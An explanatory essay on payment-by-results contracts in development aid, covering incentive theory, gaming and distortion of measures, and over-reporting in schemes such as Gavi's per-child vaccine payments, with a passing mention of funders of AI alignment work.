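# Payment by Results in Aid: Gaming, Caution and Neglected Work, and the Case of Milestone Funding for AI Alignment Organizations

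## What payment by results is and why aid donors adopted it

Payment by results is a form of development aid in which the donor pays at least part of the money only after a check confirms that the recipient has achieved results both sides agreed on in advance. The recipient may be a government, a charity, a clinic or a company. Many donors have tried the method since about 2008, and the most committed was the Department for International Development (DFID), the ministry that ran British aid until 2020. Any funder that pays others for work it cannot watch closely faces the same choice between trusting them with money up front and paying for what they deliver. This includes funders of organizations that work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

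### How the contract works

Ordinary project aid pays for inputs. A donor that wants more children to read agrees a budget with a charity or a ministry for salaries, textbooks and training, and releases the money as the work proceeds. Dijkstra (2023), in *Payment by Results in Aid*, a review of 48 sources for a Swedish government expert group, notes that under this arrangement nobody knows whether the outcomes the donor wants will follow. Under payment by results, the donor and recipient sign a contract that names a result and a price. The recipient finds the money to start and does the work, and the donor pays after an independent checker has verified what changed.

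Suppose a town wants its schoolchildren to learn to swim. It could hire an instructor by the hour, rent the pool and buy the floats, and it would owe that money even if no child learned anything. Or it could offer the instructor £60 for every additional pupil who can swim 25 metres by December. Of the town's 200 pupils, 80 can already swim that far. In December an examiner from another town tests all 200 and passes 130, so the town pays £3,000 for the 50 additional pupils.

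In aid contracts, the number of pupils who can swim 25 metres is called the *measure*, the indicator on which payment depends. The 80 who could swim at the start are the *baseline*, the level above which the town pays for improvement. The price of £60 a pupil is the *tariff*, and the examiner's visit is the *verification*. Lessons are an *output*, something the programme delivers directly. Pupils who can swim are an *outcome*, the change the town wanted. The instructor can teach as he likes, but he needs savings because he has to rent the pool in spring and isn't paid before December. A flu outbreak in test week could also reduce his fee, however well he taught.

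Aid donors classify these contracts by who gets paid, which also affects who loses money if the results are not achieved. DFID's *Sharpening incentives to perform* (2014), the department's strategy for payment by results, has three categories. In *results-based aid*, a donor pays a recipient government. Gavi, the international vaccine fund, has paid governments for each additional child vaccinated. In *results-based financing*, the money goes to a service provider, such as a charity, clinic or company. In northern Uganda, DFID paid individual health facilities for improvements in maternal and child health. In a *development impact bond*, a private investor puts up the money and the donor repays the investor according to the results. In 2014 DFID was preparing such a bond to fight sleeping sickness in Uganda, where the disease passes from cattle to people. Investors would pay for vets to treat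 cattle, and DFID would repay them according to the number of animals treated (an output) and the fall in the parasite's prevalence in blood samples (an outcome). The investors stood to make a modest return if the treatment worked and a significant loss if it did not.

The share of payment that depends on results varies widely. DFID set no minimum, so a contract could withhold all of the money until delivery or only a small fraction. The department advised paying small organizations mostly up front because they can absorb less risk. In northern Uganda, it supplied essential medicines and small seed grants before there were any results.

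### Which contracts count

DFID used the term "payment by results" broadly. By its own count, 71% of the service contracts it issued centrally in the year to September 2013 made some payment conditional on a verified result. Such terms are common in ordinary contracts, such as those with builders, and the figure does not show how many of the suppliers faced a real risk of losing money.

*The Conceptual Basis of Payment by Results* (Clist and Verschoor, 2014), a DFID-funded paper, sets two stricter tests. Delivery risk must pass to the recipient, because payment depends on an outcome that the recipient influences but doesn't fully control. The donor must also pay only on verified results, since a contract without verification is a standard contract.

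The test about risk excludes contracts that pay for actions the donor can observe. If the town pays its instructor per lesson and posts a clerk at the poolside to count them, the clerk can see everything the town is paying for. An instructor who turns up is certain of his fee, regardless of luck or how well he teaches. The town has bought an action and checked that it took place, which Clist and Verschoor describe as simply an audited contract. They add that a donor who can observe the action does better to pay for it directly, since a cautious recipient will want a higher price for carrying risk. Paying on outcomes makes sense where the donor cannot see the effort and has to infer it from what changes. The usual theoretical case for payment by results rests on formal models of this trade-off between effort and risk. Clist and Verschoor leave impact bonds out of their analysis, partly because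 it is often unclear who ends up holding the risk.

### Why donors adopted it

Donors had already tried other ways of getting results from governments. Under conditional aid, governments promised reforms in return for money but, as Dijkstra recounts, often carried them out only superficially or not at all. Around 2000, many donors turned to budget support, which goes directly into the national budget for the government to spend as it chooses, provided it meets certain standards at the outset, which governments did not always do. Donors began using the accompanying talks to press for clean government and free elections, then suspended payments, and many bilateral donors gave up on budget support around 2010. Payment by results then appealed to donors because it tied the money to something a government had already done.

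Donors also had political reasons at home for adopting payment by results. It fitted a wider fashion for running public services by targets, and donors had endorsed "managing for results" in the Paris Declaration of 2005. Clist (2018), in *Payment by results in international development*, notes that the method spread during and after the global financial crisis, when aid spending held up while other public budgets came under strain, and he doubts that this was a coincidence. Ministers needed results to show sceptical taxpayers. Dijkstra concludes that in health and education, the wish to "show results" at home often seems to have counted for more than the effectiveness of the aid.

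The date when payment by results began depends on how it is defined. Clist follows an earlier account that dates the first programme to 2008, when the World Bank's Health Results Innovation Trust Fund started work with British and Norwegian funding. Dijkstra uses a broader definition that includes the European Union, which has tied part of its budget support to results since 1999, and Cordaid, a Dutch charity that has financed health care this way since 2001. The most ambitious design came from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, which proposed "cash on delivery" aid, in which a donor pays a government a fixed sum for each unit of an outcome and lets the government choose the method.

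Official enthusiasm peaked with DFID's strategy of June 2014. Justine Greening, then the minister, wrote in the foreword that she wanted payment by results to be "a major part" of how the department operated. It was to become the normal form of contract with suppliers, and the department promised to publish independent evaluations. The department counted 21 programmes under way that paid for outcomes, including seven funds with around 100 projects in total, and at least 17 more in planning. The strategy also sensibly listed reasons to hold back. Officials were to ask whether the obstacle was weak incentives rather than a lack of finance or technology, and whether the likely benefits exceeded the costs of design, verification and risk. If nobody could measure a suitable indicator, or checking it cost too much, another kind of aid might be better.

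Clist reports that by 2016 DFID had 19 programmes with an element of payment by results. They were worth £2.2 billion over several years, of which about 30%, or roughly £660 million, depended on agreed outputs or outcomes. DFID's total budget in 2016 alone was £9.9 billion, so even the world's leading user of the method had made only a small part of its spending conditional on results. Sources disagree on how many projects used the method. In the Girls' Education Challenge, a large DFID fund with 37 projects, 25 had a results component according to the 2014 strategy, but 15 did according to Clist's later count.

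### What supporters promised and critics feared

Supporters made four main promises, all of which appear in DFID's strategy. Recipients would concentrate on performance because their income depended on it. They would be free to choose their own methods, since the donor no longer prescribed inputs, which would produce innovation. Public targets would let citizens in donor and recipient countries see what the money had bought. The donor would no longer carry nearly all the risk of failure. The Center for Global Development cared less about the incentive than about the relationship between donor and government. It expected donors to stop supervising and governments to start answering for outcomes.

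Dijkstra observes that freedom of method, one of these promised benefits, is an advantage only over project aid. Budget support already gave governments the same discretion, without the cost of measuring and verifying results. A donor that mainly wanted innovation could therefore have got it by trusting a recipient that shared its aims.

DFID acknowledged some of the dangers in a short note, *Payment by Results*, which called the method "largely an unproven tool" and warned of cherry-picking and short-termism. Cherry-picking means serving the people for whom the result is easiest to reach. A swimming instructor paid by results, for example, might take pupils who can already swim 20 metres and leave out the frightened ones. Bond, the umbrella body for British development charities, reported cases where the method had led to less innovation, higher costs and less attention to marginalized groups.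 Robert Chambers, whom Clist quotes, feared that organizations unable to hit their targets would face a choice among dropping out, bankruptcy, pleading for mercy, laxer verification, glossy reports and lies.

Other doubts concerned governments. In *Payment by Results hasn’t produced much in the way of results*, a post on an Oxfam blog, Green (2016) argued that supporters had taken an incentive that might work on a person and applied it to an institution. A payment to a finance ministry does not obviously change what a district official or a teacher does. He also thought that contracts of about three years leave no time to experiment and fail, so recipients would stick with proven methods. And he feared that the data would go to donors and not help poor people hold their own governments to account.

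Green reports two further objections. The economists Paul Clist and Stefan Dercon argued that a government which already wants the result should get the money at the start. Norway's aid agency noted that if a government does not want the result, the long record of conditional aid suggests that a reward will not change its mind. Together, these objections limit the case for payment by results to governments that want the result to some degree but would not otherwise make it a priority. There may be many such governments, but a donor would have trouble identifying them.

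### Use in 2025 and 2026

The British government abolished DFID, the method's chief sponsor, in 2020 and moved its work into the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). *Little Britain or Great Britain?* (Hill, 2026) reports that the FCDO's aid spending is due to fall by a third in real terms over three years. Total UK aid will drop from £15.3 billion in 2023 to £8.8 billion in 2027-28, according to the aid watchdog's figures in Civil Society's *‘Devastating picture’ as UK aid expected to fall to historic low*. It is unclear how much of the remaining aid the FCDO still pays on results. *The work of the Minister for International Development* (International Development Committee, 2026) records that the development minister, Kirsty McNeill, told MPs in September 2026 that she would keep to four policy "shifts". Britain is to behave more like an investor than a donor, strengthen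 other countries' systems instead of running services, offer expertise where it used to give grants, and let local people take the lead. Payment by results is not one of these shifts, and support for a health system is harder to price by the unit than vaccinations or safe births, so the method probably has less scope in British aid than it had ten years ago.

In the United States, the language of results has moved the other way. Under the America First Global Health Strategy of September 2025, the State Department is signing health agreements with partner governments, most of them covering 2026 to 2030. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) describes the central bargain, in which American funding declines while the partner pledges to spend more of its own money. By 19 November, 36 countries had signed, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America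 First Bilateral Health Agreements*. Whether this is payment by results depends on which part of the agreements one considers.

The main grant is budgeted by inputs rather than results. The State Department's *MOU Template Companion Guide* tells negotiators to set yearly targets for outcomes such as maternal mortality, but to build the budget from inputs (laboratory supplies, health workers' salaries and data systems). Many agreements also let Washington cut funding if a country misses its health targets, but usually in general terms, without a set price for each result. This resembles the older conditional aid more than a results contract.

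The penalties for failing to co-finance are more exact. Whiteman, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trump Administration Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding*, examined 17 agreement texts and found that five countries stand to lose a dollar of US funding for each dollar they fall short, while Uganda and Côte d'Ivoire stand to lose two. But a government's own health spending is an input too, and largely an action that the government controls and an auditor can see, so by Clist and Verschoor's tests this is an audited condition.

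Eleven of the 17 agreements come closer, with a "performance incentive" for meeting targets, mostly for health processes and outbreak response. In most cases, an eligible country receives a share of a common pool in proportion to its population, up to a cap. The cap ranges from $1 per person per year in Uganda to $10 in Eswatini, but is a flat $75 million for Ethiopia and Nigeria. The agreements do not state the size of the pool, so a health minister cannot work out how much money the country would receive for meeting its targets. Beating a target by a wide margin appears to earn nothing extra. The incentive is also added to a shrinking grant. Whiteman and colleagues calculate that planned American funding across 18 countries in 2030 is 59% below its earlier level.

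The clearest case of payment by results is one level down, in the awards that carry the money to ministries, charities and companies. The State Department's *Guidance for U.S. Government Operations under the America First Global Health Strategy* (2026), issued in May, extends performance-based payment to all new and existing awards, and the department expects to reimburse costs only rarely. A companion document, *Performance-Based Approaches* (2026), makes a fixed payment per unit of independently verified improvement the "required starting point". Its example is a target of 10,000 tuberculosis patients notified, with payments as the count passes 2,500, 5,000, 7,500, 9,000 and 10,000. On paper, this contract meets both of Clist and Verschoor's tests. Where such a contract is not feasible, officials may pay for milestones, which include completed plans, tenders and hiring. A visiting official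 can observe many of these directly. The document also allows mixtures, and in its example half the money reimburses costs, 40% is paid on milestones and 10% on outcomes.

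## What theory predicts when money follows a measure

Economists study contracts like the swimming instructor's with two models. In the principal-agent model, the recipient has one task, and the donor weighs the extra effort it can buy against the cost of making the recipient bear risk. In the multitask model, the recipient has several tasks, and payment on a single measure can draw effort towards the wrong tasks.

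### Effort against risk

The principal is whoever wants something done, here the donor, and the agent is whoever does it, here the recipient. The model originally described a landowner and a sharecropper. Clist and Verschoor set it out for aid in its simplest form. The recipient puts in effort *a*, which the donor cannot see, and output is

y = a + noise

where the noise is luck, such as a flu outbreak in test week. The donor pays

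w = s + by

where *s* is a fixed sum and *b* is the incentive strength, the amount by which the recipient's income rises when output rises by one unit. If a unit of output is worth £1 to the donor, *b* = 0 describes an ordinary grant. At *b* = 1 the recipient gains or loses the full value of every change in output.

Suppose effort *a* costs the recipient a²/2, so that each further unit costs more than the last. The recipient then works until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at a = b. If risk did not matter, the donor should set *b* at 1. The recipient would supply one unit of effort, producing output worth 1 at a cost of 0.5, so the surplus (the value of the output minus all costs) would be 0.5. The fixed sum *s* only determines how the two sides divide that surplus.

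But a recipient that dislikes risk wants extra money for accepting an uncertain income. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, puts this premium at b²·rσ²/2, where *r* is the recipient's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. Doubling the incentive strength *b* quadruples the premium. With the cost of effort assumed above, the best *b* becomes 1/(1 + rσ²). If rσ² equals 1, the best *b* is one half, and the surplus drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

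Payment by results therefore suits work in which results depend much more on the recipient's effort than on luck, which economists call a high ratio of signal to noise. *12 Principles for Payment By Results (PbR) In International Development* (Clist and Dercon, 2014) states this condition correctly. The summary table in Clist's 2018 review reverses it, listing a low ratio as a point in favour. *Payment By Results In Development Aid* (Clist, 2016) makes the same mistake when discussing how to choose a measure, though the surrounding argument makes clear that Clist means a high ratio.

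The formula assumes a tariff that pays the same for every unit, but many real tariffs have steps. In the State Department's example, payments are made as the count of tuberculosis patients passes 7,500, 9,000 and 10,000. James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a single step with a heavy penalty for falling short can beat any straight-line tariff if the recipient acts only once. But recipients usually act every day and can watch the count. A clinic that has found 9,100 patients with a week to go, and cannot reach 10,000, earns nothing by finding another. If a new count starts in January, it may do better to register the next few patients then. Gibbons cites the food company Heinz, which paid division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen on the previous year. The managers shifted shipment dates and paid in advance for services so that earnings grew steadily, at some cost to the firm.

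### When donor and recipient want the same thing

The model so far assumes that the recipient values the output only as a source of income, which is unfair to most charities and health ministries. Ignoring risk, a charity that works as if each unit of output were worth 0.8 to it without any payment would supply 0.8 units of effort under a plain grant, at a cost of 0.32, for a surplus of 0.48. The best results contract for this charity would set *b* at only 0.2 and raise the surplus to 0.5. That gain of 0.02 might not cover the cost of verification. For a recipient that cared nothing for the output, the best contract would set *b* at 1 and add 0.5 to the surplus, 25 times as much.

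*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which introduced the multitask model, makes the general version of this point. When the donor and the recipient share an objective, the donor gets the best attainable result without incentive pay.

Clist and Verschoor were therefore surprised that DFID's draft criteria for choosing payment by results included shared aims, a criterion DFID later dropped. DFID's better argument was that a government that shares the donor's aims is less likely to cheat on the measure. Clist and Verschoor accept this but reply that shared aims also remove the benefit of paying for results, and they doubt that there is a convenient midpoint. They also see a tension between asking for results that would not have happened without aid and expecting those results to continue once the aid stops. Clist and Dercon are less certain what this means in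 practice. Governments whose priorities are already close to the donor's may be the most willing to shift them slightly, and in 2014 there was little evidence either way.

Payment can also displace an existing motive. When day-care centres in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents came late, apparently because they now regarded lateness as something they had paid for. DFID had begun to withhold part of a contractor's fee for late delivery, and Clist and Verschoor expected a similar effect. They predicted that more contractors would meet the deadline, but that those who missed it might take even longer because they had already paid for the delay. Most of the research behind this worry is about individuals, and an organization with a board and a budget may react differently.

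### Two tasks and one measure

The principal-agent model assumes that *y* is everything the donor cares about and that the donor can measure it. Neither assumption is likely to hold in aid. Clist and Verschoor give the example of a donor that wants an educated and productive workforce and pays a government according to how many children complete primary school. The government can improve the teaching, or it can clamp down on dropping out and repeating years. Both may do some good, but the clampdown raises the completion figures more than better teaching does and improves the workforce less.

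The multitask model separates the goal *y* from the measure *p*. Let a₁ be effort on teaching and a₂ effort on the clampdown, and suppose that

y = 2a₁ + a₂

p = a₁ + 2a₂

The two efforts together cost the government (a₁² + a₂²)/2, and the donor pays w = s + bp. A unit of teaching effort earns *b* and a unit of clampdown earns 2*b*, so the government chooses a₁ = b and a₂ = 2b. The goal is then 4b and the cost of effort is 2.5b². The surplus, 4b − 2.5b², peaks at 1.6 when *b* is 0.8. A donor that could dictate both efforts would choose a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1 and get a surplus of 2.5. The best contract on this measure therefore loses 36% of that surplus. Raising *b* further doesn't help, because it increases both efforts in the same wrong proportion.

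The measure also depends partly on luck, and a cautious recipient will demand a premium for bearing that risk. If rσ² is 5, the premium is 2.5b², which lowers the best *b* to 0.4 and the surplus to 0.8.

| Incentive strength *b* | Teaching a₁ | Clampdown a₂ | Measure *p* | Goal *y* | Surplus without risk | Surplus if rσ² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
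| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 0 | −6.4 |
| Donor dictates effort, fixed payment | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A donor that judged the measure correctly but overlooked the recipient's caution would set *b* at 0.8 and gain nothing. At 1.6 the measured result doubles, but the cost of effort cancels the whole benefit even without any risk.

The figure of 0.8 comes from the angle between two arrows, one for the goal and one for the measure. The goal's arrow goes two steps along the teaching axis and one along the clampdown axis, while the measure's goes one step along the teaching axis and two along the clampdown axis. The angle between them is about 37 degrees, and its cosine is 0.8. If the arrows pointed the same way, the cosine would be 1, and paying on the measure would be as good as paying on the goal. If they were at a right angle, the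 cosine would be 0, and the donor should pay nothing on results. Gibbons shows that the best *b* is this cosine multiplied by the length of the goal's arrow over the length of the measure's. The lengths are equal here, so the best *b* is the cosine. If each action counted double in the measure, the best *b* would be 0.4 and the government would do exactly the same work.

The measure is 4.0 under both the best contract that ignores risk and the ideal efforts, but the goal is 3.2 under that contract and 5.0 under the ideal efforts. An inspector could confirm that every completion record was accurate and still not know which of the two had happened.

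Competition for contracts may make this worse. Suppose two charities bid to deliver a measured result of 4.0. One cares about the children's education and would use the ideal mix of efforts, which costs 2.5. The other cares only about the fee and uses the mix that raises the measure most cheaply, which costs 1.6, so it can underbid the first. Clist and Verschoor predict that over many rounds of bidding, organizations willing to work only toward the measure would replace those that share the donor's concern. This prediction is theoretical, and they cite no aid programme where it has happened.

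### Gaming and distortion

Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke. It dropped the scheme after finding that typists were spending their lunch breaks tapping a single key. This is *gaming*, action that raises the measure but does nothing for the goal. In the notation above, y = a₁ and p = a₁ + a₂, where a₁ is typing and a₂ is tapping. If tapping is as tiring as typing, a typist will do equal amounts of each, and half the keystrokes the firm pays for will be worthless.

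The government that clamps down on repeated years is a different case because some of what it does is useful, but it does too much of that and too little teaching. This is *distortion*, a shift of effort towards useful but over-rewarded work and away from work the goal needs more. Nobody has lied or broken a rule, and each decision could be defended on its merits.

Clist and Dercon argue that donors worry too much about gaming, because it is morally objectionable, and too little about distortion. They expect distortion to be more pervasive, based on reasoning rather than a count of cases, but the reasoning is fairly strong. A supervisor can see gaming, such as a typist tapping one key, and forbid it. To detect distortion, a donor would have to know what mix of work the recipient should have chosen, and a donor that knew this could have written it into an ordinary contract.

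Some cases fall between the two. Sears, the American retailer, paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs customers authorized. Mechanics talked customers into repairs they did not need, and by 1992 California officials were preparing to shut down the chain's repair business in the state. An unnecessary repair is plainly gaming, but a repair the car would have needed in another year is harder to classify. In the model, the classification depends on how the extra action affects the goal, and the donor usually cannot observe that effect.

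### Why a high correlation is not enough

An indicator that tracked the goal in the past may not track it as well once a donor pays for it. Completion and learning, for instance, tend to go together across countries, but that relationship comes from a time when nobody was being paid to raise completion. Suppose that governments differ only in how much effort they put into schools, and that each divides it equally between teaching and the clampdown. Then *y* and *p* both equal three times the effort on each task, and they are perfectly correlated. Once the donor starts paying at *b* = 0.8, the measure is 4.0 and the goal is 3.2. A donor that relied on the old relationship would think it had bought a quarter more than it had.

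Keystrokes must have looked even better, since before the piece rate nobody had a reason to press a key except to type.

A measure and a goal can also be correlated because the same luck affects both. In Gibbons's example, a company's earnings and share price rise and fall together with the business cycle. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's earnings still has every reason to neglect investments that would pay off later, which the share price also reflects. In aid, a good harvest might keep children in school and also leave them better fed and readier to learn. School completion and learning would then be correlated, but the donor could not infer from this how a ministry would respond to payment. George Baker, whose work on the multitask model Gibbons draws on, concluded that a donor or employer should look at whether the actions that raise the measure also raise the goal. He conceded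 that this is much harder to estimate than an ordinary correlation.

The popular summary of this problem is Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the original observation in 1975. British officials had noticed stable relationships between the money supply and other quantities, and he remarked that such regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 writing on the auditing of British universities. The law is too strong if taken literally. In the worked example, the measure still responds to useful work after the donor starts paying according to it, and the best contract produces a surplus of 1.6, whereas a wholly self-interested government would produce none without it.

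Some direct evidence supports the weaker version. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, whose 2008 study Clist and Verschoor cite, compared performance measures with stand-ins for the true goal and found that a measure tracked the goal less closely once it carried a reward. One response is to keep a second measure that does not affect payment. Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, recommends separate tests without stakes because teachers gain nothing by coaching pupils for them. Clist and Dercon likewise advise caution about any success that appears only in the measure the donor pays for.

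### Weak incentives

Clist and Verschoor report Neal's argument that some incentive pay is worthwhile even when the only available measure is poor, as long as neither action does harm. The worked example supports this, since with no risk every *b* between 0 and 1.6 gives a positive surplus. Even a *b* of 0.1 yields 0.375.

The proviso about harm is essential. Suppose the clampdown keeps disruptive pupils in class and sets the others back, so that y = 2a₁ − a₂. The government still responds to the payment with a₁ = b and a₂ = 2b. The damage from the clampdown then exactly cancels the benefit of the teaching, leaving y = 0, so any payment on completion, however small, only wastes effort.

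Neal's argument also assumes a recipient that would do nothing useful without the payment. Where teachers are often absent, as in parts of India, this is nearly true, and a crude incentive may do a lot of good. A committed organization has more to lose, because its staff already do some of the unmeasured work. The worked example further assumes that doing more of one task does not make the other harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when tasks compete for the same time, a fixed payment can be the best contract even for a recipient that is indifferent to risk.

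Firms seem to choose performance measures much as the model recommends. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examines bonus contracts for managers at American car dealerships, using data on how risky, distorting and easy to manipulate each measure was. The dealerships appeared to base the main bonus on the best available measure by these criteria, and to weight it according to its quality. They then used other measures to balance the manager's attention across tasks. An aid donor with a single indicator and a three-year contract is less able to do this.

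### Leaving the measure unstated

A donor might also decline to say how it will judge success. Real contracts are often vague, even about things a court could easily check, and Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, showed that this can be deliberate. When some parts of performance can't be verified, it is often best to leave verifiable parts out of the contract as well. Earlier explanations for vague contracts pointed to the cost of writing long ones or to limited foresight.

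Clist and Verschoor develop this into an argument about aid. Suppose a donor has several flawed measures, and announcing any one of them would distort the recipient's work. The donor instead gives a fixed grant and says that the next grant will depend on how well this one went. The recipient knows what the donor wants but doesn't know which measures the donor will check, so its safest course is to pursue the goal itself. Clist applies the argument to grants for better government, where a recipient facing stated targets could hold a sham election or hire a compliant auditor.

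In the worked example, suppose the donor may judge the government either by completion, p = a₁ + 2a₂, or by classroom inspections that pick up only the teaching, q = 3a₁. Paying on either measure alone would distort effort. But a government that thinks the two equally likely, and does not mind the risk, will respond to their average, 2a₁ + a₂, which is exactly the goal.

The donor in this example could instead publish both measures and give them equal weight. The government would choose the same efforts and face less uncertainty. Staying silent is therefore worthwhile only if the donor would also consider things that both sides can see but neither could prove to an outside checker, such as whether a ministry's reforms are sincere. The donor cannot write good judgement on such things into a tariff.

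The arrangement also depends on both sides expecting to work together again. Gibbons calls such understandings relational contracts. No court enforces them, so each side must value its reputation too much to break its word. Clist and Verschoor add that the donor must be good at telling strong recipients from weak ones and must award grants regularly. If the donor misjudges recipients, or if recipients suspect that renewal depends on politics, the incentive disappears and the arrangement loses its advantage over an ordinary grant.

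A donor can also base payment on both measured results and judgement. Lincoln Electric paid its factory workers piece rates, but about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on the supervisor's opinion of the worker's cooperation, dependability and new ideas. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* formally models such mixtures. In the model, judgement offsets the distortion from imperfect measures. But if the objective measure is very good, a promise to reward performance by judgement may stop being credible, because the employer could break it and still do well by relying on the measure alone.

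Renewal works more like a promotion than a bonus, since the donor rewards good work with something other than a payment per unit. In *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments*, Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz (2025) model employers that can use both. The best scheme in their model withholds prizes such as promotions after failure, grants extra ones after success, and only sometimes includes a cash bonus. They suggest this helps explain why career rewards are everywhere while performance pay is fairly rare.

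### Measure, agent and principal

Clist's two articles group these conditions into a measure-agent-principal framework. The *measure* should be hard to game and cheap to verify, and it should reward the mix of work that the goal requires. The recipient should have no private knowledge of how the measure would change without the payments, or the donor may pay for an improvement that would have happened anyway. The *agent* should be able to influence the result and to bear some risk and delay, and should not already want exactly what the donor wants. The *principal* must be able to sign a contract long enough for good work to show, and to withhold the money if it doesn't appear.

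No contract can satisfy all of these, because some conflict with each other. Clist (2016) gives the example of choosing between paying for outputs and paying for outcomes. A ministry has close control over how many teachers it trains, so payment on that number carries little risk, but training more teachers may not improve children's education. Payment for what children learn is closer to the goal and lets the ministry choose its own method, but it also makes the ministry's income depend on other things that affect learning, such as harvests and epidemics. In the models, paying for outcomes rather than outputs narrows the angle between measure and goal but increases the noise. Duvendack applied the framework to 81 studies of payment by results in health and found that 60% of the evidence concerned measures of output.

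## False reporting and the limits of verification

The donor usually sees only a report of the measure, although the models in the previous section assume that it sees the measure correctly. A vaccination figure, for example, starts in a clinic's register, goes into a district total and then a national one, and then determines a payment. The number can rise at each of these steps even if nobody has vaccinated another child.

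### From the clinic to the payment

Clinic registers are often wrong even before anyone has a reason to falsify them. In Sierra Leone, researchers compared the immunizations children had received with clinics' records. *Strengthening State Capacity in Health with Administrative Data in Sierra Leone*, by the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that the clinics' existing register was correct for 79% of the children and a newly introduced one for 72%. Suppose a clinic vaccinates 100 children a month and records 75 of them. If it starts to record 90, its reported total rises by a fifth, and a donor that pays per recorded child will pay for 15 more children, although the clinic is vaccinating no more than before.

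Khan and Mustafi (2026), in *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data*, found that about 36% of the household visits health workers reported never happened. The share rose from about one in ten on Mondays to two-thirds on Saturdays, as the weekly deadline approached. This looks more like workers catching up on paperwork than planned fraud. Paying for a reported number does not always make it less accurate. Workers reported more honestly when their pay was linked to reported visits, perhaps because this gave them a reason to make the visits earlier in the week.

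The district office then adds up the clinics' returns. Clist cautions that over-reporting can happen without deceit, since officials may recheck the figures that look low and accept the rest. Suppose ten clinics each vaccinate 1,000 children, but clerical errors lead five of them to report 900 and five to report 1,100. The errors cancel out, so the district total of 10,000 is correct. If officials query the five low returns and correct them to 1,000, the total becomes 10,500, which is 5% too high even though every correction was accurate.

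A national ministry calculates vaccination coverage by dividing the number of vaccinated children by the total number of children, which it may not know. In 2017, 45% of Tanzania's districts reported coverage above 100%, according to Gavi's *Annex* to a 2018 review of its payments, probably because the population data were inaccurate. Researchers at the United Nations University found that Covid-19 vaccination rates calculated from the same count differed by up to five percentage points, depending on the population estimate. This does not affect a donor that pays per vaccinated child, but if payment depends on coverage, a ministry can raise its income by using a lower population estimate.

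Finally, if the baseline is too low, the donor pays for children whom clinics were vaccinating all along.

### Gavi's $20 for each additional child

The best-studied example of false reporting under payment by results is the scheme that Gavi, the vaccine fund, introduced in 2000. It offered governments $20 for each additional child who received DTP3, the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). At first only countries with coverage below 80% could apply, but Gavi later dropped this limit. Gavi based the payments on the countries' own administrative reports.

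Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared official reports of vaccination coverage with estimates from household surveys, on which no payment depended, in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. They tested whether the gap between official and survey figures was larger when a country was receiving Gavi's payments, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them. The payments significantly increased the gap. In the 51 countries that had received them, official figures implied 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, compared with 7.4 million based on the surveys (95% uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). At $20 a child, Gavi should have paid about $150 million, but it had paid $290 million.

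Over-reporting began before the payments, however. According to the University of Washington's press release on the study, *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), official global coverage in 1999 was 81%, already 12 points above the survey estimate of 69%. By 2006 the gap was 16 points. In Mali and Niger, official coverage was close to 100%, while survey estimates were closer to 50%.

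Simple cheating also does not explain all of the results. Of the 47 countries the press release classifies, 39 overstated the increase and eight understated it. A commentary at the Center for Global Development argued that the eight understatements are hard to explain if the bureaucrats were clever and greedy. That is a fair objection to treating the whole gap as fraud, though it does not show that the other 39 countries were honest. Lim said he and his colleagues did not know exactly why the gap was so large. He mentioned poor recording in health centres and pressure on workers to meet their supervisors' targets, but he also said the gaps began to widen when Gavi's funding started.

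Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, found an effect that sounds much smaller. In *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a summary for the Center for Global Development, they estimated that Gavi's policy caused DTP3 coverage to be overstated by 5% across 41 African countries. But Gavi paid for the change in the number of vaccinated children, and a small overstatement of coverage can make up a large share of a reported increase. Worldwide, survey coverage rose from 70% in 2000 to 74% in 2006. If a country with that record reported accurately in 2000 but overstated its coverage by 5% in 2006, it would report 77.7%, a rise of 7.7 percentage points instead of 4. Nearly half of the reported improvement would be false, about the same proportion as Lim and colleagues found.

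Sandefur and Glassman also distinguish cases where governments mislead donors from cases where service providers mislead governments. They place Gavi's scheme in the first group and primary schooling in the second. When African governments abolished school fees and began paying schools a grant per pupil, the gap between official enrolment figures and household surveys grew by about 10 percentage points. A donor that pays a ministry may therefore face both problems at once, since even an honest ministry can pass on figures that its clinics or schools have inflated.

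Some evidence suggests that the payments did not distort the reports. *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017) matched 71 household surveys with official figures for children in the 2009 to 2013 cohorts. If the $20 payment had led officials to inflate DTP3 figures in particular, those figures should have differed more from the surveys than the figures for other vaccines did. The median gap was 27 points for DTP3 and between 26 and 30 points for the others. The gap was larger in countries eligible for Gavi's support, but this was true for every vaccine.

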